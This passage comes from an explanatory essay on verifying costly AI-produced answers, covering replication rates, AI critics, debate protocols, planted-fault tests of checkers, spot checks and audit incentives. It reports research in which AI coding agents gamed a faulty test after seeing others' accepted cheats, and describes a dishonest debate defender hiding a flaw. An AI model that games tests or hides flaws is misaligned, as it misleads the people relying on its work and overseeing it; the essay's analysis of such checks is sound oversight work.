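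Missing information caused much of the trouble. None of the 193 experiments was described completely enough to repeat without asking the authors for details. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and gave no help or no reply for 32%. For 68%, the team couldn't get any of the original data. In one case, the authors agreed to share a piece of DNA, but the legal agreement still wasn't final after more than a year, so the team made the DNA from scratch.

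Plans that experts had approved often failed in the laboratory. Two-thirds of the experiments the team started needed changes, and the team could make all the changes in only 41% of those. One plan required a gene to be active in at least 80% of a batch of tumour cells. The team tried new cells, new materials and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80% and gave up as the costs rose, leaving the original finding untested. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* describes four papers for which laboratory work began but produced no outcomes, and seven with incomplete results.

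The whole process took 197 weeks on average, or nearly four years, including 90 weeks for the experiments. The final cost was about $53,000 per experiment, or roughly $2.65 million for the 50. Errington and colleagues suggest that this is modest compared with what other researchers lose by building on a finding that doesn't hold up. That comparison also matters more to a buyer than a comparison with the cost of the original work. By the threshold for a conclusive check, and leaving out the cost of waiting four years, a $53,000 replication of a finding with even odds of being right is worth buying instead of trusting the finding if acting on a wrong one would cost more than $106,000.

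### How often findings hold up

The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) applied seven criteria to the project's completed experiments. The table covers effects that the original papers reported as positive and gave as numbers.

| Criterion | Share of effects that met it |
|---|---|
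| The new effect is in the same direction | 79% |
| Old and new data combined are statistically significant | 62% |
| The new effect is in the range predicted from the original | 58% |
| The new effect is significant and in the same direction | 43% |
| The new effect is inside the original's margin of error | 43% |
| The original effect is inside the new one's margin of error | 18% |
| The new effect is at least as large | 3% |

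The 79% is less impressive than it looks, because pure noise would give 50%. The 62% includes the original data, which were already favourable. If all the original effects had been real and as large as reported, about 87% of the new effects should have been significant and in the same direction, twice the actual share. The median new effect was 85% smaller than the median original effect.

A replication counted as successful if it met at least three of the five criteria that also work for original findings of no effect. By that standard, 46% of replications succeeded overall. The rate was 40% for positive findings and 80% for findings of no effect.

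The US defence research agency DARPA funded SCORE, a programme that covered the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the final results, which appeared in April 2026. The team tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded with 49%, by the usual test of a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that success rates ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen measures.

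The best-known earlier project, from 2015, repeated studies from 100 psychology papers and matched the original results 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). Errington and colleagues also cite a pooled figure for psychology and results from Bayer and Amgen, two drug companies that tried to repeat promising findings from cancer research and related fields.

| Project | What it repeated | Success rate |
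|---|---|---|
| Amgen | Promising findings for new therapies | 11% |
| Bayer | Promising findings for new therapies | 25% |
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 papers | 39% |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 112 effects | 46% |
| SCORE, 2026 | 164 papers | 49% |
| Psychology, pooled | 307 replications | 64% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The companies released very little about which studies they chose or how they repeated them, so outsiders can't judge the two lowest figures. SCORE started replications for only 198 of 1,500 eligible papers, selected partly by what was feasible and who was available. Still, across fields and methods, a published positive finding had roughly an even chance of replicating, even though it had normally been through peer review.

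In SCORE, the median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Part of such shrinkage occurs because journals prefer significant results, which tend to be overestimates. A buyer whose AI system picked the most striking result from a large dataset should expect similar shrinkage, and should make any replication large enough to detect a much smaller effect than the one in the answer.

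SCORE also tried two cheaper checks that need no new data. Repeating the original analysis on the original data gave at least approximately the same result for 74% of 143 papers. In the other check, at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers in their own way. About 74% of these analyses led to the original conclusion, and 24% found no effect or were inconclusive. The different measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a paper that passed one kind of check was not much more likely to pass another.

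### What a failed replication shows

Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being true, and the replication is large enough to have an 80% chance of success if the effect is as big as the original study reported. The cancer project planned for at least an 80% chance. A false finding would pass about 2.5% of the time by luck.

| If the finding is true, its real effect is | A true finding passes | Chance it is true after a pass | Chance it is true after a failure |
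|---|---|---|---|
| As large as reported | 80% | 97% | 17% |
| Half as large | 29% | 92% | 42% |

A successful replication is strong evidence in both rows. A failed one is strong evidence that the effect isn't as large as reported, but if effects usually shrink by half, the failure barely changes the odds that some effect exists. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect, the replication would need about four times as many subjects. Whether that is worth paying for depends on whether an effect half as large would still be useful to the buyer.

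A replication can also fail because the team repeating the study made a mistake, or because the effect may need conditions that nobody wrote down. A successful replication doesn't rule out a design flaw that both studies share.

People also tend to look for explanations only when they dislike the result. In one of the cancer studies, the team couldn't get all the original cell lines, and reviewers of the plan raised no concern about the substitutes. After the replication found no significant effect, reviewers pointed to the different cell lines as a possible reason. They may have been right, but if the difference mattered, they should have objected before anyone had seen the data. So a buyer should get the producer to agree in writing, before a test begins, on which result would count as a failure.

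Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine for selecting which ideas go on to trials in patients. The replication projects show that it lets many weak findings through, but Kane and Kimmelman also want to know how often it rejects real ones. A stricter test would let fewer weak findings through but reject more real ones, which in medicine could mean losing a drug that works.

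### Choosing what to replicate

Few buyers can afford to replicate everything in a long answer. They can use the budget formula to rank claims by how much expected loss a replication would remove per dollar. Suppose an AI-written research report contains three findings, and a replication would expose 90% of wrong ones.

| Finding | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Cost of replication | Loss avoided per dollar |
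|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $100,000 | $53,000 | $0.85 |
| B | 10% | $2 million | $53,000 | $3.40 |
| C | 50% | $2 million | $500,000 | $1.80 |

The buyer should start with B, even though it is the finding most likely to be right. A isn't worth replicating at all.

Skipping a check often does the most damage just before an expensive commitment. Errington and colleagues describe how the ALS Therapy Development Institute tested more than 100 potential drugs in mice, including ones that earlier studies had found to slow the disease, and saw no benefit from any of them. Eight of the compounds had gone into clinical trials, which involved thousands of patients and failed. The trials cost millions of dollars, far more than repeating the mouse studies first would have cost.

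Forecasts can help estimate the chance that a finding is wrong. SCORE asked people to predict which findings would replicate, using either structured group discussions or prediction markets, in which participants trade on the outcome. The predictions were right 76% and 78% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Both figures use the best-performing scoring method, so they may slightly overstate accuracy. Three automated systems weren't consistently effective, but SCORE began in 2019, so their results are poor evidence about current AI models.

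Suppose a company has 100 findings, half of which would replicate, and forecasters correctly identify 77% of each kind. Replicating all 100 at $53,000 each costs $5.3 million, or $106,000 for each finding that holds up. If the company replicates only the 50 that forecasters expect to succeed, it spends half as much and confirms 38 or 39, at about $69,000 each. But it also discards 11 or 12 findings that would have replicated. That is acceptable for a company that needs a few reliable leads, but not for one looking for a single rare success.

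### Which lessons carry over to AI answers

Scientists put their names on their papers and suffer if the work turns out to be wrong. Ma adds that producing even a plausible paper used to take so much expertise and labour that the effort kept out some unreliable work. An AI model has no career to protect, and it can write a convincing wrong answer as easily as a right one. One bad answer among thousands may hardly affect the provider's reputation. A buyer therefore has less reason to trust an AI answer than a reviewer has to trust a colleague's manuscript.

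Journals depend on volunteers and can't easily ask them for more than a few hours, but a buyer such as the scan company can pay a reviewer for ten days and specify exactly what to check. The 30% detection rate comes from short, unpaid, general reviews, and a longer, more focused review should catch more.

An AI answer is also much cheaper and faster to repeat than an experiment. The scan company could order the same work again for about $6,000 and have it in hours or days, compared with $53,000 and years for an experiment. If the two runs disagree about whether a particular method can lose a pixel, at least one is wrong. If they agree, the company can rule out some accidental errors, but both runs may rest on the same misunderstanding. Running a model again is closer to giving the same data to another analyst than to collecting new data. When an answer depends on a laboratory measurement,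 a second run only repeats the reasoning about that measurement, so someone still has to check the measurement in the laboratory.

Missing details, which the cancer team struggled to get, are the easiest problem for a buyer to avoid. SCORE at least approximately reproduced 91% of papers when it had both the original data and the code, but only 38% when it had to rebuild the data from public sources. An AI agent's code, data, settings and record of actions can be saved automatically while it works. The buyer should include them in the order, because a year later the provider may have deleted the files or retired the model.

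## Using AI models to help people check

The scan company's specialist costs $1,000 a day and can read the written argument once in a day, if it is short. An AI model can read it for a few dollars, as many times as the company likes. The model's verdict alone is of little use until the company knows how often such verdicts are wrong. But the model can also leave the specialist less to judge by listing suspected faults, breaking the answer into parts, solving the problem again, or arguing with another model while a person decides which is right.

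### Pointing a person to suspected faults

To get criticism, the company gives the model the argument and asks it to list every place where the argument might fail. For each place, the model should quote the passage, explain the problem and, if it can, supply an example, such as a small scan on which the routine would lose a pixel. The specialist then goes through the list. The examples are the most useful part because the company can run them without trusting the model's reasoning.

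Suppose the critic flags a real fault 80% of the time and also raises 20 false suspicions, which take the specialist a day to dismiss. The probability of an undiscovered fault falls from 20% to 4%. If the specialist then reads the argument as before, the best reading time falls from 10.6 days to 7.4, and the total expected cost falls from $12,600 to about $10,400. The saving is small because the specialist would have found most of these faults anyway.

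A critic is worth far more if it catches faults that the specialist can't. When the specialist couldn't detect 30% of the possible faults, such as a problem with how scanners label their files, the expected loss from those faults was $120,000. A critic that caught 80% of them would reduce that loss by $96,000.

The list can also do harm if the specialist checks only the flagged passages. The probability of a fault then stays at 4%, for an expected loss of $80,000, so the specialist should still read the rest of the answer.

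Long lists of suspected faults are tedious to check but often worth finishing. Dismissing one suspicion takes about 25 minutes, or $52. With $2 million at stake, checking is worth the cost if the suspicion has more than about a 1 in 38,000 chance of being a real fault that nobody would otherwise find. With $5,000 at stake, the chance has to be more than about 1 in 100.

### Breaking an answer into parts

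A model can also list the claims that a conclusion depends on, state how they combine, and suggest how to check each one, such as by running a program, looking up a source or asking an expert. A person should first confirm that the listed claims are together enough to establish the conclusion, because nobody will check a claim that is missing from the list. This breakdown resembles the blueprint that Ma wants authors to supply, but the model reconstructs it afterwards and may misread what the author meant.

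Looking up facts is cheap compared with producing an expensive answer, but not compared with producing ordinary text. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models write misleading news articles, then had an AI agent check the claims using web searches.

| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Checking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 cents | 21.6 cents | 169 |
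| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 cents | 17.9 cents | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 cents | 15.5 cents | 3.6 |

The ratio varies mainly because the price of writing varies. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article, and web searches made up about two-thirds of that. A buyer who set the checking budget as a multiple of the writing price could have been wrong by a factor of almost 50. A thousand checks of this kind would add about $180 to a $6,000 answer, but they would be shallow, with fewer than five searches each, and the agent couldn't settle claims that needed an expert or private data.

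Checking every part of an answer can be wasteful. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of checking an AI coding agent on 500 programming tasks. To check a step (one action, such as editing a file), the system generates three possible actions and a model picks the best. The table shows results for an agent built on the model MiniMax-M2.7.

| What the system checks | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no checking |
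|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step, with the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Every step, with a small model | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| 3.4% of steps, with a small model trained for this | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| Three finished attempts, with the agent's own model | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| Three finished attempts, with a perfect judge | 82.2% | 3.00 |

With a second agent, checking every step cost between 2.03 and 3.99 times as much as no checking and made almost no difference to the results. Selective checking raised that agent's success rate from 72.6% to 74.3% and cost 13% more. These gains are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, and the totals leave out the cost of running the small model. The evidence that checking everything is expensive is therefore stronger than the evidence that selective checking helps.

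For the agent in the table, each extra task solved by selective checking cost about as much as five ordinary attempts, compared with about 135 when the small model checked every step. In an earlier trial, the system did well when it checked only the steps in which the agent was wrapping up its work. Checking at regular intervals helped less. It therefore makes sense for a person with limited time to check the agent's decision that it has finished.

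The last two rows of the table show how much accuracy depends on the judge. At least one of the three attempts was right on 82.2% of tasks, but when the agent's own model chose between them, accuracy was hardly better than with a single attempt.

### Solving the problem again

A fresh model can also answer the original question without seeing the first answer. The buyer decides beforehand what will count as agreement, then compares the two answers and has a person examine any disagreement. This works best when the answer is short, such as a number or a yes or no, because two long designs may differ in many ways that don't matter.

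The fresh model shouldn't see the earlier work, because agents copy each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that included a test correct code couldn't pass, and told them not to write code that merely gamed the test. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

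Rejecting cheats didn't fully prevent cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats still cheated. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid's experiments on a forbidden shortcut in programming suggest an inexpensive precaution for a buyer who sends back a bad answer, which is to start the next attempt in a new conversation without the rejected answer. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved on to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents that saw no teammates' work on their first problem. Because the shortcut was forbidden, the experiments don't measure how often two models make the same honest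 mistake.

### When two checkers miss the same faults

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 4%, but if they miss exactly the same faults, the second checker adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%. In general, the share that both miss is

m² + r · m(1 − m)

Here m is the share of errors each checker misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. The scan company expects to lose $400,000 if it runs no check, so a second checker is worth the following amounts.

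| Correlation | Both miss | Expected loss left | Loss removed by the second checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | $16,000 | $64,000 |
| 0.25 | 8% | $32,000 | $48,000 |
| 0.5 | 12% | $48,000 | $32,000 |
| 1 | 20% | $80,000 | $0 |

A pair can even do better than 4% if each checker is good at finding what the other misses.

Adding more AI checkers doesn't help find faults that they all miss. Suppose no model can detect 10% of the faults, and each model independently misses one in nine of the rest. One model then misses 20% of the faults, two together miss about 11%, and ten together still miss about 10%. Iyengar's eight AI judges seem to have had shared blind spots on one set of mathematics questions. Using models from different developers may make their misses less correlated. Running the routine on real files should help more, because a test doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the argument.

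### Debate over one disputed step

In a debate, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides a narrow point that the models disagree on. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large change to a program. The attacker claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The attacker then disputes one step that relies on a library of existing code, and the defender cites the library's documentation. When the attacker replies that the company runs a different version of the library, the person only has to look up which version is installed.

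Having two AI models debate an answer could save a lot of human time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that the number of human judgements can stay fixed while the computation grows. In its simplest protocol, the defender writes out every step, the attacker disputes one, and the judge checks only that one. If a specialist needs five minutes per step, reading an argument of 1,000 steps takes about 10 eight-hour days, and reading one of 10,000 steps takes about 104. In a debate, the specialist would judge one step in either case, though they might need some background to understand it.

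*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. For a computation of s simple steps, the number is at most log₂(s) + 3, or about 23 bits for a million steps. Doubling the number of steps raises this limit by one bit. Nearly all of the bits give the location of the disputed step. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it does not cover how long a person needs to understand the disputed step.

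The 2023 result has more realistic debaters but still assumes a lot:

- A person with enough time could have checked the argument by reading all of it.
- Both models can accurately predict how people would judge any step.
- People's judgements are reliable. The theory allows for random variation between judges, but it is an open question what happens when people are consistently wrong about some steps.
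- If judgements vary, the conclusion doesn't depend too strongly on small changes in them.

A fixed number of judgements can also be enormous. When people's judgements vary, the defender predicts what share of people would agree with a step, and the judge tests the prediction by asking people. For example, the defender of a review of research on caffeine and learning might exclude one study and predict that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in that study. The published protocol has to measure that share to within about a fifth of a percentage point. Even when the conclusion is no more sensitive than the individual judgements (K = 1 in the paper), the protocol's constants require about 20 million judgements of the one disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean, with different constants. A buyer would use a much rougher version, since 100 people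 are enough to estimate a share to within 10 percentage points, but the proof doesn't cover the rougher version.

The saving also depends on the attacker finding the fault. If the attacker misses 20% of real faults, the judge never sees them, and the scan company still has a 4% chance of a faulty routine however good its judge is. The company needs to know the attacker's detection rate, as it would for any other critic.

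### When neither side can find the flaw

A dishonest defender can construct an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can locate the mistake. Suppose the defender claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both models can use a fast test to learn that the number has factors, but not what they are. The defender divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the attacker has to guess which. If it picks a range that contains no factor, the defender wins.

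Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It also arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments. The 2023 protocol avoids it by making the defender write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which the producer may be unable to do.

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 method, the defender splits its claim into parts, and the other model, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. The defender then has to pick a part and label its probability too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part until a person can judge what is left, so the method doesn't need the whole argument.

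If one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The defender will most likely pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, the estimate is off by about one point. The defender's reward is proportional to these errors, so it gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can beat a dishonest defender on average with a comparable amount of computing.

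The drawback is that the estimator can defeat some correct arguments by doubting many of their parts a little. To be sure of winning, an honest defender needs a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion much. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the conclusion is that most of them do. The chance of overturning that conclusion is at most four times the largest chance that any one study is wrong. For an argument with 100 steps that must all be right, the limit is 100 times the largest chance that any one step is wrong, so a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to defeat it.

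The method therefore works better for conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence than for long proofs. But long proofs can often come with a Lean certificate.

It is too early to rely on these guarantees when buying a single answer. They describe averages over many questions for models trained to play this game, and an ordinary pair of models may play it badly. Experiments have given some evidence that debate makes judgements more accurate, but mostly with AI models judging as well as debating. The theory is also still changing. A July 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper corrected a definition of stability that had caused an error in its main theorem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which only one model answers the checker's questions, which would remove the need for a capable opponent.

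### Measuring a checker with planted faults

The scan company can test an AI checker the way the BMJ tested its reviewers, by planting faults and counting how many it finds. This is easier with a model because it can read hundreds of copies without tiring or remembering earlier ones.

To test the model that will do the checking, the company should start with faults that matter to it. Good sources are its own past bugs, mistakes the specialist thinks are plausible, and the provider's discarded routines, if someone knows why they failed. The model being tested shouldn't invent the faults, because it can't plant one it wouldn't recognise. The company then puts one fault in each copy of the argument, so that the model can't stop after finding an easier one. It also adds a similar number of copies with no planted fault to measure false alarms.

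A detection should count only if the checker identifies the planted fault. Otherwise, a checker that complained about every copy would get a perfect score. The checker should also get the same instructions as in real use, including anything they say about how common faults are, because the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment often checked nothing when told that errors were rare.

If the checker finds 40 of 50 planted faults, or 80%, its true detection rate for faults like these is probably between 66% and 90%. The company should also count each kind of fault separately, because the average can hide a weakness. If the checker found all 30 arithmetic slips but only 10 of 20 missing assumptions, a company mainly worried about missing assumptions should assume a detection rate of 50%. The AI reviewer that let through only 1 of Vaid's 172 cheats was very good at catching one kind of cheat, but that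 is little evidence of how well it would catch a subtle mistake in an honest argument.

Planted faults can also measure the correlation between two checkers. Suppose each misses 20 of 100 planted faults. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 4. If they both miss 12, the correlation is 0.5, and the second checker is worth half as much to the company as an independent one. With 100 faults, the true share that both miss could be anywhere from about 6% to 20%, but that whole range is above 4%, so the two aren't independent.

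The company should treat the measured rate as an upper estimate, as with the mistakes planted for the specialist. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the checking model or the producer.

### Judgements to leave to people

Planted faults only work where someone knows the right answer, which nobody does for many judgements, such as whether a research plan is worth funding. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers scored proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale and the researchers felt strongly confident.

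The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of models is unreliable. Still, nearly all of them scored close to chance.

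The test measures agreement with people, who could be wrong about which proposals would succeed. A reader of *TASTE* also objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they talked, and 68% afterwards when they were strongly confident. A buyer who needs this kind of judgement should pay for two people and have them discuss it.

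Models do much better when they can measure the results of their choices. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems and could see the results of each experiment before the next. To reach the same score, Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human attempts, and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. But when *rTaste* (2026) had AI agents propose inexpensive experiments and then choose among them, they were worse at judging their proposals than at making them.

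The scan company can therefore let a model do more of the checking where a test will soon expose its mistakes, such as when checking whether a file decompresses correctly. People should decide what the routine has to preserve, including the labels as well as the pixels. They should also decide how large a loss to assume and how much risk to accept on behalf of patients. A model can help by listing ways a damaged scan might hurt someone, but the company is responsible for these decisions.

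## Spot checks and what they can show

Suppose the scan company likes its first routine and orders more, one for each type of scanner its customers use. A full check of each routine costs about $10,600 and takes more than ten days, so the company would like to do spot checks, looking at only some of the routines or only some steps of each written argument. Checking a sample of routines shows how often the provider gets one wrong. Checking a sample of steps is meant to show whether a particular routine is wrong, but a random sample is usually poor at that.

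### Checking some of the answers

Call the share of faulty routines f. If the company picks n routines at random, the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − f)^n. When f is 45%, five picks will all be sound only about 5% of the time, and when f is higher, even less often. A company that checks five routines and finds no fault can therefore rule out fault rates above 45%, with the usual 5% risk of being misled. Setting (1 − f)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives the 95% upper bound after n clean checks:

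1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean checks | The fault rate could still be | Cost at $10,600 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $53,000 |
| 10 | 26% | $106,000 |
| 29 | 10% | $307,000 |
| 59 | 5% | $625,000 |
| 299 | 1% | $3.2 million |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $31.7 million |

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. The true rate may be 5% or zero, but five checks can't reliably distinguish either from 40%. One fault among the five would raise the bound to 66%.

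The formula also assumes that the check finds every fault. If planted faults show that it finds only 80% of them, the bound after five clean checks rises from 45% to 56%. The bound describes the provider's work in general. If the company bought only ten routines and found no faults in the five it checked, it can be 95% sure that no more than three of the ten are faulty, but all three could be among the five it didn't check.

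The company should pick the sample at random, after delivery. If the provider knows beforehand which routines the company will check, or the company picks the ones that are quickest to read, the company can't use the result to judge the rest.

Even a long clean record doesn't justify skipping the check on an answer that could do great damage. After 299 clean checks, the company could use 1% as a cautious value of p. With a possible loss of $2 million, the budget formula would still give 4.6 days of checking. It gives zero only when p is below 0.1%, and showing that would take 2,995 clean checks. If the possible loss were $20,000, the formula would give zero for any p below 10%, which 29 clean checks would support. Sampling across answers therefore suits a buyer with many low-stakes answers of the same kind.

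### Checking some of the steps

If 1% of the steps in a long argument are faulty, a random sample of 299 steps has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty step. The arithmetic is the same as in the table. The result barely changes whether the argument has 50,000 steps or 5 million, so a random sample can expose sloppy work with little checking.

A spot check is much worse at finding a single mistake than at detecting that there are many. If an argument of 500 steps has one fatal fault, the chance of finding it equals the share of steps checked, so checking 50 steps gives a 10% chance and a 95% chance requires checking 475. If five steps were wrong, checking 50 would find at least one fault 41% of the time, and if 25 were wrong, 93% of the time. If the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its argument contains one fatal fault, finding no fault in 50 steps should lower that only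 to 18.4%, which is hardly worth the specialist's time.

One remedy is to focus the checks on critical steps. Suppose the specialist marks 50 of the 500 steps as critical, because many later steps rely on them or because they look shaky, and judges that they carry half of the risk. Checking 40 of these and 10 others then gives a 41% chance of finding the fault, for the same amount of work. A blueprint of the kind Ma proposes would make the critical steps easier to identify. Some of the sample should still come from the other steps, because the specialist may have misjudged the risk and a producer that could predict the sample might be careless everywhere else.

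### Making a fault show up everywhere

The other remedy is to ask for the answer in a form where an error in one place spreads to many. For example, a slope and a starting height determine a straight line. A producer could send those two numbers, or it could send the line's height at 1,000 points. Two different lines cross at most once, so if the producer gets either number wrong, at least 999 of the 1,000 heights will also be wrong. A checker who can work out the correct height at any point would almost certainly catch the mistake by testing a single random point.

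Computer scientists proved in the early 1990s that something similar is possible for every formal mathematical proof. By the PCP theorem (short for "probabilistically checkable proof"), anyone who has such a proof can rewrite it so that a checker can judge it with 99% accuracy by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen letters, whether the proof is ten pages long or ten million. The rewritten proof is longer, but its length grows only as a fixed power of the original length.

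The checker tests whether the letters it reads fit each other and the rules of logic, without knowing in advance what they should be. A false statement has no valid proof, so any attempt to prove one must break a rule somewhere, and the rewriting spreads that error over much of the text. If a cheat alters a few letters to hide the error, most of the evidence remains, and altering many leaves letters that no longer fit together.

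The theorem doesn't apply directly to an ordinary report because it needs a claim whose every step a machine could check. A report on a drug or a market rests on measurements and judgements, and rewriting a wrong measurement in the new form would preserve the error. Rewriting also can't reveal omissions. When a formal proof exists, there is often little reason to check only a sample of it, since checking all of it can be quick. Sutherland reported that independent programs needed only minutes to check the entire 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

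A buyer can still use the idea. In double-entry bookkeeping, each payment appears in two accounts, so the totals won't match if a clerk mistypes one entry. The scan company could use checksums, which are short codes that a program computes from a whole file. Even one wrong pixel changes the code. If the company stores the code for each original scan, it can delete the original and still check years later that the decompressed scan produces the same code.

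### Auditing as a deterrent

So far we have treated the provider's fault rate as fixed. But a provider that expects an audit may take more care, which would also improve the answers that nobody checks.

Suppose the provider has promised to test each routine on files from every type of scanner, and could save $2,000 by skipping those tests. An audit of its records would show whether it ran them. The provider has no reason to skip the tests if the probability of an audit multiplied by the penalty is at least $2,000. The company could audit 20% of its orders with a penalty of $10,000, or 2% with a penalty of $100,000. Gary Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment* described this trade-off. Audits use up resources, while a fine mostly moves money from one party to another, so rare audits with heavy fines can deter just as well at a lower cost.

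Heavy fines, like liability, have limits because a provider can't pay more than it has and may refuse a contract that could ruin it. Careful providers also pay fines if the fines are for faults instead of skipped tests. Suppose the tests lower the fault rate from 20% to 5%. If 20% of orders are audited, the fine for a fault must be about $67,000 to make the tests worthwhile. An honest provider would then pay an average of about $670 per order in fines and add it to its price. It is therefore often better to audit how the provider worked. *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing*, about a trial of audits in academic laboratories, makes the similar point that any laboratory can claim to follow good methods, but the claim is useful to others only if they can verify it.

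The inspection game, unlike Becker's trade-off, doesn't assume that the buyer sticks to its audit rate. Suppose an audit costs the company $1,000, an unnoticed failure to test costs it $20,000 on average, and a provider that fails an audit has to do $10,000 of extra work. Each cell gives the company's result, then the provider's, compared with an honest job and no audit.

| | Provider runs the tests | Provider skips the tests |
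|---|---|---|
| Company audits | −$1,000, $0 | −$1,000, −$8,000 |
| Company doesn't audit | $0, $0 | −$20,000, +$2,000 |

If the company always audited, the provider would always run the tests and the audits would be wasted, but if the company never audited, the provider would always skip them. The game is therefore in equilibrium only when both sides choose at random. The company audits 20% of the time, so the provider does equally well whether it runs the tests or skips them. The provider skips them 5% of the time, so the expected benefit of an audit equals its cost.

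Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate to 10%, but the provider still skips the tests as often as before, because the company audits less when it expects more honesty. Cheaper audits do reduce skipping. If an audit cost $500, the provider would skip the tests only 2.5% of the time.

The company does even better if it can commit to an audit rate in advance. In the balanced game it loses $1,000 per order on average. If it instead promises to audit slightly more than 20% of orders, and the provider believes it, the provider always runs the tests and the company pays only about $200 per order. The promise is hard to keep after a long run of clean audits, when each new one looks pointless. To help keep it, the company could let a random draw decide which orders to audit and give the audit budget to someone who can't spend it on anything else.

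A buyer can also use the producer's report to decide when to audit. In 1979, the economist Robert Townsend studied a lender who can't see what a borrower earned without paying to examine the books, a problem known as costly state verification. If audits can't be random, the best contract is an ordinary loan, in which the lender examines the books only when the borrower reports being unable to pay. Similarly, a buyer should audit the reports that would profit the producer if false. If the scan company pays only for routines that work, it needs to check claims of success but not admissions of failure.

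Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random audits do better than a rule of always auditing certain reports, and that the best scheme also rewards people when an audit shows they told the truth. If the scan company's provider won't accept a penalty above $5,000, the company would have to audit 40% of orders. If it also paid the provider a $5,000 bonus for each audit passed, auditing 20% would be enough again. The bonus would cost an average of $1,000 per order, but a provider expecting the bonus could lower its price by that much.

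### What a penalty means for a model

A model has no money to lose, so a fine can't deter it. Rejecting its bad work may not deter it either, since about a third of the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated after seeing a reviewer reject a teammate's cheat. A penalty has to work through the supplier or through training.

Utah, which lets a few companies' AI systems prescribe medicines on trial, penalises the supplier. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's outputs. Under the office's agreement with another supplier, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), if Doctronic can't present an adequate plan for fixing a failure, it loses its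 exemption and the state can again enforce its licensing laws against it. These penalties give the supplier a reason to improve the model, but only the supplier can decide how.

One way to use audit results is to train the model on them, rewarding answers that pass and penalising those that fail. The argument for this is that training changes what the model does in every later conversation, including those nobody audits. Doing good work may be the easiest way for the model to score well if it can't tell which answers an auditor will examine.

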